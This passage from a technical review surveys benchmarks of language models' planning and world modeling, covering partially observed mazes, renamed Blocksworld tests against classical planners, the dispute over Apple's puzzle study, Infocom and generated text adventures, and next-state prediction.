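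In a final experiment, a program walked the corridors and backed out of dead ends, and the model only chose a branch at each junction. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 2% to 94% on 7-by-7 mazes and from 0% to 70% on 15-by-15 mazes. But because the program undid every mistake, even random choices would eventually reach the goal, so much of the gain may come from the program.

### Mazes seen a piece at a time

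When the model sees only its surroundings, it has to keep a map as it goes. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine models on three grids of 19 by 21 squares. Each move revealed the 5-by-5 area around the traveler, and the harness added it to a drawn map. The models knew where the goal was and had 400 moves to get there. Without worked examples, the three best took this many moves on average:

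| Layout | Shortest route | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 26 | 26 | 29 | 60 |
| S-shaped channel with side bays | 25 | 48 | 52 | never arrived |
| Maze with dead ends | 24 | 32 | 43 | 56 |

GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal every time. Most of the other models rarely did, apart from two that always solved the easiest layout. Moving at random reached the goal in 3% to 8% of runs. The weaker models tended to go up and to the right and then got stuck in corners, sometimes for more than 100 moves. This was partly because the harness kept only the current map, the previous one and the last move in the prompt, so a model couldn't see that it had been going in circles.

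The shortest route is also an unfair standard, since nobody could know it without seeing the whole grid. A better standard would be a program that runs breadth-first search on the map known so far, treating unseen squares as open, and searches again whenever it meets a wall. Sandfuchs and colleagues did not include such a program, so it's unclear how many of GPT-5's 23 extra moves in the S-shaped channel were avoidable.

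*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) uses much smaller mazes but gives the model much less information about them. The model is told the size of the grid and its starting square, then sees only the result of each move. It has to find a key, a treasure chest and the exit. Some mazes have rivers that carry the model in an unknown direction, or pits that lead to other pits.

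Larger size and added hazards both made mazes harder. On plain 3-by-3 mazes, a light version of Gemini 3.1 Flash succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs, compared with 17% to 24% for random moves. On plain 4-by-4 mazes, it succeeded in 39% of runs, compared with 9% for random moves, but GPT-5 mini did not beat random moves. On 5-by-4 mazes with rivers and pits, random moves succeeded 3.2% of the time within 200 steps, and no small model did better. GPT-5 mini succeeded in 3% of runs, the Gemini model in 1%, and GPT-4o mini and MiniMax M2.7 in none.

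Stronger models did better on the 5-by-4 mazes, though Potapov ran them only a few times. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 40%. When the models had to write themselves a note before each move, their success rates rose to 60% and 70%. The notes recorded the traveler's position, what it had explored and where it meant to go next, but seldom a full map. Potapov infers that the models had not worked out this information internally. But the notes also gave them more room to reason, which could have helped on its own.

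### Frontier models in late 2026

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports the most recent figures for leading models, on drawn mazes of 30 by 30 characters. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 26% of 50, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%, all with reasoning effort set to "high".

These scores understate how well the models find routes. An answer counted only if it redrew the whole maze correctly with a shortest path marked. Each model failed 14 to 21 mazes because its route reached the goal but was longer than necessary. Accepting any unbroken route would therefore at least double the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed, nearly always because the model miscopied a row, writing 29 characters instead of 30. The models might well have done better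 with edge lists, which the test did not include.

Even so, they did not carry out an exact search. They wrote 11,000 to 14,000 tokens per maze on average, out of 100,000 allowed, which is probably enough to write out a breadth-first search of a grid this size. A looped transformer with only 1.8 million parameters, trained on 1,000 of these mazes, solved about 99% of new ones. This transformer, which can do nothing else, works by repeatedly ruling out options for each square.

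Larger graphs remain difficult at low reasoning effort. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark built on real-world graphs, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 63% of yes-or-no questions about whether one node can be reached from another, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Mazes shown as images are harder still. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that two recent frontier models solved 18 of 100 mazes, and none that contained a switch. A text version of the same mazes, which could separate errors in reading the image from errors in planning, is not yet available.

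A model that can write code can use a program to search a graph instead of working through it step by step in text. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers many kinds of graph problem, and accuracy on it falls steadily as graphs grow from 10 to 10,000 nodes. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs that loaded the graph from a file, it solved 86.9% of problems at 10 nodes and 50.5% at 10,000. Almost all of that drop came from programs that crashed or returned nothing. Among programs that returned an answer, accuracy was 87.1% at 10,000 nodes, the same as at 10 nodes.

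## Planning with rules stated in unfamiliar words

In a maze, every action is a step to a neighboring square, and walls are the only restriction. Most environments have several kinds of action, such as unlocking the door in the six rooms, and each is possible only under certain conditions. The prompt has to include those conditions, and the model has to plan with them.

### Writing down a planning problem

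Researchers often write such environments in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the actions and the predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of objects, such as "block b is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the statements it makes true or false. A task file then names the objects, lists what is true at the start and states the goal. A simple program can check whether a plan is valid, which means that each action's preconditions hold when the action occurs and the goal holds at the end.

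The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another block, or unstack one from another block. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, built tests for language models from Blocksworld and a package delivery domain. They also made disguised copies, in which either misleading English words or random strings replace the names. Here is the action of taking block b off block c in plain and misleading words:

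| | Plain names | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Action | unstack b from c | feast b from c |
| Preconditions | b is on c, b is clear, the hand is empty | b craves c, province b, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand holds b, c is clear | pain b, province c |
| Becomes false | b is on c, b is clear, the hand is empty | b craves c, province b, harmony |

Suppose block b is on block c and the goal is to have c on b. The plan is to unstack b from c, put b down, pick c up and stack it on b. The disguised version has the same actions under different names. The goal there is for c to crave b, and the plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b.

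A classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the stated rules, treats names as labels and does equally well on both versions. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) recount in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that Drew McDermott introduced such renaming to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were not built around particular domains. The renaming test applies the same method to language models.

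### The recall argument

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, used the test to argue that language models do not plan. Subbarao Kambhampati is a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his group created PlanBench. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model works as an approximate memory of its training text. It rebuilds likely continuations word by word, so it can produce something close to the plans it has read.
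2. Renaming the actions and objects makes this kind of recall less effective, because the new names have no connection to the remembered plans.
3. Renaming does not affect a system that plans from the stated rules, as classical planners show.
4. GPT-4's performance collapsed after renaming.
5. So GPT-4's successes on the plain version came from recall rather than planning.

The evidence for the collapse was strong. Three models attempted 600 small problems, each with three to five blocks, without seeing an example. The table shows how many each model solved. The last two rows come from a follow-up paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

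| Model | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

In a small comparison study, 39 of 50 people solved a plain problem. GPT-4 did better on problems with misleading words when its prompt included an example that wrote out the state after each action, but it solved only 54.

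*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a fine-tuned model on renamed Blocksworld problems. The model had trained only on problems with ordinary names, and it solved none of the renamed ones. It tended to ignore the new names and write actions recalled from the original Blocksworld instead of following the rules in its prompt.

The early reasoning model o1-preview broke the pattern by solving more than half of the problems with misleading words. Its lower score on random strings is hard to interpret, because Valmeekam and colleagues say they also switched those prompts from ordinary English to PDDL. GPT-4 had solved only half as many plain problems in PDDL as in English. o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger plain problems, which took at least 20 actions. By late 2024, the best model's success depended heavily on both the names used and the size of the problem, but recall no longer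 explained all of that success.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the test much harder in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include running an elevator, painting floor tiles, directing planetary rovers and pushing boxes around a warehouse. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They have since added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

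The models had one attempt at each task and no tools. The prompt contained the rules, the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in this research, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects.

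| Solver | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | none |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |

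Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than LAMA even when names were replaced with random strings. It solved 14 fewer tasks than with the original names, but chance could explain some of the drop because it attempted each task only once. In the Transport domain, it solved four more tasks after the renaming, as did Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld. GPT-5 solved fewer tasks in all eight domains, and its total drop is too large to be explained by chance.

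Results differed greatly between domains, which the totals don't show. On plain tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners in four domains and lost to all three in the other four. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 of 45 tasks, while the best planner solved 31. In the rovers domain, it solved 16, while the weakest planner solved 28. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

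*Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) describes a recipe that solves any Blocksworld problem in time proportional to its size: put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed this recipe in its reasoning. A valid plan for hundreds of blocks therefore shows that the model applied the rules and tracked the state accurately, but not that it did much search. In Sokoban, the warehouse domain, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini solved 15 of 45 plain Sokoban tasks, and the best planner solved 22.

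The planners also typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialized chips and orders of magnitude more energy. A model could hand the problem to a planner, but that would not show whether the model can use the rules itself.

### Blocksworld rewritten as a graph

A model may recognize Blocksworld even when every name is a random string. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, rewrote the whole description. In their version, blocks are nodes in a graph, the table is a root node, and the hand is a "transfer node" that can hold one node at a time. Unstacking a block becomes detaching a node from its parent. The towers become branches from the root node, much like the branches of the star graphs, but here the model may reason in writing and has to take the branches apart.

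They designed most of the problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here n is the number of blocks in the tower the model must build, and depth(b) is the number of blocks above block b at the start. Removing each block above b takes two actions, and so does placing each block of the new tower except the lowest. In one of the problems, the goal is to put b3 on b16, with seven blocks above b3 and three above b16 at the start. The shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

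With ordinary names, Gemini 3 Pro could still find plans when the new tower had more than 100 blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 and failed consistently beyond 150. A second series of problems increased the height, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks together. Failures again began earlier in the graph version, though the largest problem Gemini solved was a graph. So the model can plan without a description in terms of towers and tables, although familiar terms make it more reliable.

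Two other claims in the study call for more caution. LAMA could no longer solve the problems at about 25 goal blocks, but the only time limit that Bohnet and colleagues mention for the planners is 60 seconds, while Corrêa's group allowed 30 minutes in its comparison. In the series with a growing number of goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%, although Bohnet and colleagues call its plans almost perfectly optimal. When two goal blocks started in the same tower, the share with a shortest plan fell to 10%.

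Successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. This steady rate suggests that the model works through the plan one action at a time in its chain of thought.

### What else renaming changes

Kambhampati's conclusion follows only if familiar names help with nothing but recall, but they also help a reader keep track of a problem. A reader can understand "b is on c and free to move" immediately, but has to look up three definitions to get the same meaning from "b craves c, province b, harmony".

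A test without any planning can separate the two effects. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) ran one in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. For 35 games written in a formal rule language, they gave the models the rules and a list of five moves, and asked for the exact state of the game after those moves. Since the prompt supplied the moves, the models had no plan to recall. The table shows the percentage of states that the models got completely right.

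| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 |
| Placeholders (term1, term2, ...) | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 |

Renaming lowered every score, so it interferes with applying rules as well as with recalling plans. The three kinds of new name hide the originals equally well, but dictionary words lowered scores the most, probably because their ordinary meanings conflict with their roles in the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower with placeholders than with random strings, perhaps because placeholders such as "term17" and "term71" are easy to confuse. Recall may still have played some part, since a model that recognizes chess can use what it learned about the game in training.

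Even if unfamiliar names make a model only slightly worse at applying each rule, the effect on a long plan can be large. Suppose a model applies each rule correctly 99% of the time with plain names and 97% of the time with renamed ones, and never corrects a mistake. It would complete 61% of 50-step plans with plain names but only 22% with renamed ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between plain names and placeholders widened from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten.

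Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names replaced. It solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40% of them, respectively. Half of the ordinary names should be enough to identify Blocksworld, so a roughly steady decline can be explained at least as well by the text becoming harder to read as by the model failing to recall the domain. With only 40 problems, though, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

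An older result is hard to reconcile with either explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the misleading words with a full glossary, which explained, for example, that "harmony" means an empty hand. The glossary restored the cues for recall and made the text easier to understand, yet GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems, compared with 35% when they used plain names. It apparently could not reliably translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back.

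People presumably slow down on renamed problems too. No published study appears to have given people the renamed Blocksworld, so we don't know how many of the 39 successful participants would have solved it. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from disguised logic questions and number series. Two people averaged up to 99% on both the plain and the disguised questions, while reasoning models lost roughly 20% to 30% of their accuracy. The people's scores suggest that careful readers can solve disguised problems if they have enough time, but two people are too few to generalize from, and accuracy doesn't show how much longer they needed.

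Reasoning models also take longer when the words are unfamiliar. o1-preview's average time per problem rose from 40 seconds with plain names to 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed competition tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may explain some of the remaining drop in performance.

### Practice with renamed problems

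The drop may be small in the newest models because companies trained them on renamed planning tasks. PlanBench has been public since 2022, including its disguised problems and the code for making more. Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks, which makes memorized answers unlikely but doesn't rule out training on similar tasks.

From such practice, a model might learn to recognize Blocksworld despite the unfamiliar words and then use the recipe it already knows, which would still be recall. Or it might learn to work with preconditions and effects whatever their names, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. Kambhampati argued that fine-tuning on planning problems only converts planning into recall. But if every skill that comes from training counts as recall, no result could show that a language model plans. A fairer standard is whether the skill carries over to domains the model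 has not practiced.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning gives some evidence that its success on the renamed tasks does not depend on recognizing the original domain. It consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never identified the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognition, the loss should have been larger in the domains it did not recognize.

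This is good but not conclusive evidence against recall as the main explanation, because a model may recognize a domain without mentioning it in its output. All eight domains are also public and probably common in training text. A domain invented after the model was trained would be a better test.

The recall argument was reasonable for GPT-4, which solved almost nothing without familiar names. It fails for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which keeps 94% of its score without them. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fall in between, and it is still unknown how much of their loss comes from relying on recall and how much from trouble reading the unfamiliar words.

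### Familiar names with different rules

An experimenter can also keep the familiar names and change the rules. If bishops move like knights in a game of chess, for example, a model relying on recall would mistakenly make moves that are legal only in ordinary chess. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and other models of the time 11 kinds of task, each in a standard version and a "counterfactual" version with changed assumptions. The models had some success with the counterfactual versions but did consistently and substantially worse than on the standard ones. This suggests that they relied partly on general skill and partly on habits tied to the usual rules.

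One of the formal games used by Świechowski and colleagues, a trading game called *farmers*, was an accidental test of this kind. Common sense suggests that when a player buys or grows one kind of item, any items of another kind should disappear, but the two rules that would remove them are missing. Both Gemini 2.5 models applied the missing rules anyway, and so got the next state wrong. Yet when the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission.

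Similar errors appeared in other games. In *battlebrushes*, where pieces can move only up, down, left or right, the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. In small versions of checkers, they kept facts about the white squares that the rules drop after the first position.

Most of the games had ordinary rules, and in those games the results depended on the task. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was exactly right.

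| Task | All 35 games | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| State after one given move | 95.6% | 85% |
| Complete list of legal moves | 83.9% | 15% |
| State after five given moves | 73.4% | 65% |
| Five legal moves of its own, and the resulting state | 65.3% | 10% |

Listing the possible actions was harder for the models than predicting what a given action does. Planning requires both, and a planner that overlooks a legal action may miss the only route to the goal. A list missing even one move was scored as wrong, and chess positions often allow dozens of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on games with more deeply nested rules, while the total number of rules mattered most for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

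These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher. But GPT-5.1, a somewhat later model, scored low on CL-bench, which suggests that long rule books were still difficult for it.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) reported that reasoning models break down completely once a puzzle is complex enough. It used four puzzles that can be made any size: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. It compared models that reason in writing with similar models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and gave both the same amount of computation. The models without reasoning did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds failed however much computation they had.

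Tower of Hanoi shows why critics objected to this reading. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the other n − 1 disks out of the way, then move them back on top afterwards. The minimum number of moves is therefore L(n) = 2L(n − 1) + 1, or 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and each further disk roughly doubles the total.

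If each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes ten tokens to write, a limit of 65,536 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. Even a model that followed the correct procedure perfectly would fail at 13 disks. The puzzle also needs no search, because the same short procedure works for any number of disks.

Solutions to the other puzzles grow far more slowly. According to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), Checker Jumping takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 when N is 10, and the number of moves in Blocks World grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Output limits can't easily explain failures on puzzles with such short solutions. Comparing the puzzles by the number of disks or checkers therefore mixes the difficulty of writing out a long solution with the difficulty of finding it.

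*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised the more basic problem that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, so failing to solve them reveals nothing about a model's planning. A good planner should notice that a puzzle is impossible, but that is a separate test, and early reasoning models did badly on it. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it correctly called 27 of them unsolvable and wrote a full but useless plan for 54.

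The reply also discusses a strange finding from the original study, that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew beyond their ability. Running out of room can't explain this, because a model that ran out would have used its whole token allowance. The reply suggests that the models implicitly recognized that they couldn't finish. They may instead have learned in training to give short answers when they make no progress, and the token counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

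The criticisms remove the evidence for a general collapse in reasoning, but they don't show that the models could have solved the harder puzzles. In later, more informative tests, DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in Apple's study, solved 157 of the 360 large competition tasks. GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan with 1,729 actions, which is longer than the solution for ten disks. Length alone therefore no longer stops reasoning models from producing valid plans, at least when a simple pattern of actions repeats throughout.

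## Text adventure games and long-running worlds

A Blocksworld prompt describes every block before the model starts to plan, but a text adventure game gives the model far less information. The game describes the player's surroundings, the player types a command such as "open the chest", and the game describes the result. The player never sees the whole map. Objects also move when someone carries them, so a note that was accurate fifty turns ago may now be wrong.

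A mistake in a text adventure may have no visible effect until hundreds of turns later. Suppose a player eats a loaf of bread on turn 12 and on turn 300 meets a guard who will step aside only for bread. Nothing on turn 300 refers to the earlier loaf, so the player has to remember it, realize that it mattered and return to an earlier saved game. A language model can do this only if turn 12 is still in its prompt or its notes, and it must find that line among 300 turns of text. Trimming the history makes the prompt shorter and cheaper but may remove the line.

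### The Infocom games

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic Infocom text adventures. People can need more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands to finish one. On each turn, the model gets the full history of the game, including its own earlier reasoning, and writes a brief rationale and one command. It has no notepad, map-drawing program or other tool. The harness saves the game at every step, so the model can go back to any earlier point. A run lasts at most 500 steps.

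The games' own points are a poor measure of progress because they often reward exploration or replaying. Phan and colleagues marked the essential puzzles and milestones in each game as checkpoints. A model's score for a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it reached, so a model that passes 6 of 20 and then restores an older save keeps its 30%. The final score is the average over the 25 games. Each model played once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets in the prompt. The booklets give graded, often cryptic hints, not full solutions.

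| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% |

The hints raised GPT-5's score by 32 points but GPT-OSS's by only 6. The stronger models made far more progress with hints, so much of their difficulty was evidently in working out how to solve the puzzles. The weaker models may have had trouble finding the right hint in a long document and applying it.

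The models also lost track of routes and objects. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. In *Zork I*, they misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. As the history grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, they more often repeated old actions instead of forming new plans. Extending runs beyond 500 steps brought little further progress.

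These are all 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

Complete solutions to *Zork* and similar games have been online for decades, so a model may have learned where the treasure is during training. TextQuests gives models no external tools, but this doesn't remove what they learned in training. *Playing With AI* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 and other chatbots play *Zork I*, acknowledges that the models may have learned walkthroughs of the game. MANGO has the same problem because it builds its route questions from existing text adventures.

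The hint booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's score. A model that could recite the solutions would have gained little from hints, so GPT-5 can't have had complete, usable solutions to most of these games in its weights. It may still have recalled pieces of them, such as part of a map or the answer to a famous puzzle, and the scores don't show how many checkpoints it passed that way.

A new game avoids this problem, at least for a while. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (2026) describes a ten-room dungeon that its author wrote that April. The player must collect three keys, and the hardest puzzle is a room that rotates only after the player finds a missing crank handle and carries it to the crank. Claude Opus 5, running in the author's harness, was the first model to escape. One success in a ten-room game is a small result, but the model could hardly have learned the solution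 from decades of fan sites. Later models might learn it from what they read, because the author has been writing about the game in public.

### Newly generated games

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOdyssey*, automated the writing of new games. Their method has four steps:

1. People write one base game as an example.
2. A language model writes new places, objects, characters, rules and quests as program code.
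3. Software checks the code, runs the game with simple players such as one that acts at random, and sends errors back for repair. People also test the games.
4. Language models answer questions about the new world before playing it. If they do too well, the researchers discard the game.

Some rules are hidden from the player. For example, enemies might be stronger and more aggressive between midnight and one in the morning, and the player can learn this only by noticing when attacks do the most damage.

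The first experiment used a game called *Remnant*, which has 18 areas and 83 kinds of object. GPT-5 played for 500 steps with its whole history in the prompt.

| Progress in *Remnant* | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Main quest stages completed (of 24) | 3 | 9 |
| Side quests completed | 2 | 8 |
| Areas explored | 4 | 10 |
| Kinds of object crafted | 6 | 11 |
| Kinds of character defeated | 1 | 11 |

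Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, did best of the models on *Remnant* but worse than people. Results varied greatly between games. GPT-5 completed all 17 stages of *Mark*, a deliberately simpler game, in 192 steps, but only 2 of 21 stages in *Robot Kingdom*. GPT-5 averaged 48% over six games.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models two multiple-choice tests, one on the game world (such as what a recipe needs or which areas connect) and one on the model's own run (such as where it dropped something). They did not give either test to people. The table shows how GPT-5's results in *Remnant* changed with the number of past steps in its prompt.

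| Past steps in the prompt | Main quest stages | World knowledge | Memory of its own run | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32% | 21% | 1,062 |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 59% | 2,363 |
| 20 | 1 | 50% | 38% | 6,818 |
| All | 3 | 71% | 92% | 51,857 |

The version with the full history had scored 37% on world knowledge before playing, so it learned a great deal from play. Keeping everything in the prompt also makes the total number of tokens grow with the square of the number of steps.

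The memory scores need careful interpretation because each agent is asked about its own run, and an uneventful run leads to easier questions. One GPT-5 agent, which looked up past steps in a database, acquired only 3 kinds of object and scored 84%. Another, which used the same database but also had its latest steps in the prompt, got further in the game and acquired 13 kinds, but scored 47%.

GPT-5 with its full history could answer most questions about the world and nearly all questions about its own past, but it finished only 3 of 24 stages. This was partly because it saw so little of the game. It had largely stopped exploring after about 300 steps, so its knowledge grew little after that. The agents often left objects behind when the current quest didn't need them, even though later recipes did. They also failed to use what they had already seen. Some kept trying to enter a restricted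 area during a fight, even though the prompt still contained repeated messages that they couldn't. After finishing a smaller task, they often failed to return to the main one.

Leading models now have little trouble reading the current state correctly. *TextCraft* (2026), a two-player strategy game in text, includes a quiz of 200 questions about recorded positions, such as which units can attack without moving first. All nine models answered at least 96% correctly, but their results in play differed widely. GPT-6 Astra answered every question correctly and won 96 of its 100 tournament games. The quiz shows one position at a time, however, so it doesn't test memory over a long game.

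Learning over a long series of games remains hard even when the prompt supplies the rulebook and the map. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* has models take notes while playing the opening days of a card game campaign up to 30 times. When the history reaches 250,000 tokens, the harness condenses it, so the model must record in its notes any details it will need later. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with repetition, and all scored far below an expert human's 20 out of 21. Epoch AI found that only Anthropic's Claude Fable models benefited significantly from keeping a longer history before condensing it.

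### Exploring before pursuing the goal

If agents overlook whatever the current goal doesn't require, they might do better by looking around first. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, tried this on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and crafting tasks modeled on Minecraft. The procedure has three stages:

1. The model plays practice tasks in the same kind of environment and writes down general rules, such as the exact form of valid commands. It does this once for each kind of environment.
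2. In a new task, it explores for up to 15 steps, then writes a map of the places, the objects and what it can do with them. It stops sooner if it finds no new facts and mostly revisits familiar situations.
3. It pursues the goal with the rules and the map in its prompt.

The comparison method, ReAct, works toward the goal from the first step, alternating between reasoning and acting. Both methods had the same total number of steps, so exploration left fewer steps for the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with ReAct, followed by the percentage completed with mapping first.

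| Model | Household | Crafting | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.5 → 71.5 | 35.6 → 59.6 | 1.5 → 11.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 89.1 → 95.0 | 96.8 → 99.2 | 41.2 → 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 → 99.6 | 98.8 → 99.5 | 32.3 → 41.2 |

The practice tasks gave the new method an advantage unrelated to mapping, so Liu and colleagues tested the stages separately on household tasks, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. The full method scored 5.6 to 13.0 points higher than ReAct. Without the practice stage, it still scored 3.9 to 6.3 points higher, so the map accounts for roughly half or more of the benefit. Using the practice rules without a map helped the two larger models slightly but lowered the smallest model's score from 58.5% to 55.0%.

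They also moved the object the agent was looking for partway through the task. A small model trained on 2,000 examples of exploring first dropped from 87% to 80%, while the same model trained on 2,000 expert solutions dropped from 78% to 65%. The model trained to explore was more likely to start exploring again after the change and needed fewer extra steps to recover, so its training apparently taught it to correct a map as well as make one. The method also helped Claude Opus 4.6 in 22 of the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, which come with no stated rules or goals.

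Exploring first works best where a wrong move does little harm. Where actions are irreversible, an agent would be safer predicting the result of an action before taking it.

### Predicting the next state

The most direct test of a transition rule is to give a model the history so far and one more action, and have it predict what happens next. To find out whether language models could simulate text worlds, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted them to predict what each action would change in small generated games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) review this work in *From Word to World* and note that prompting alone often gave limited accuracy.

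Li and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning. Their models had to write the environment's next response in full, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The researchers tested each prompted model with no examples in the prompt and with three. They fine-tuned small models on recorded runs, using 40,000 for each of the first three environments below and 70,000 for the simulated online shop.

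| Model | Household | Science | Text adventures | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

The small fine-tuned model beat much larger prompted ones everywhere, but exact matching penalizes a prediction that describes the right outcome in different words. GPT-5 gained 32 points on household tasks when given three examples. Those examples can't have taught it much new about kitchens, so a good part of the gain probably came from seeing how the game phrases its responses. The table therefore understates how well the prompted models know the effects of actions.

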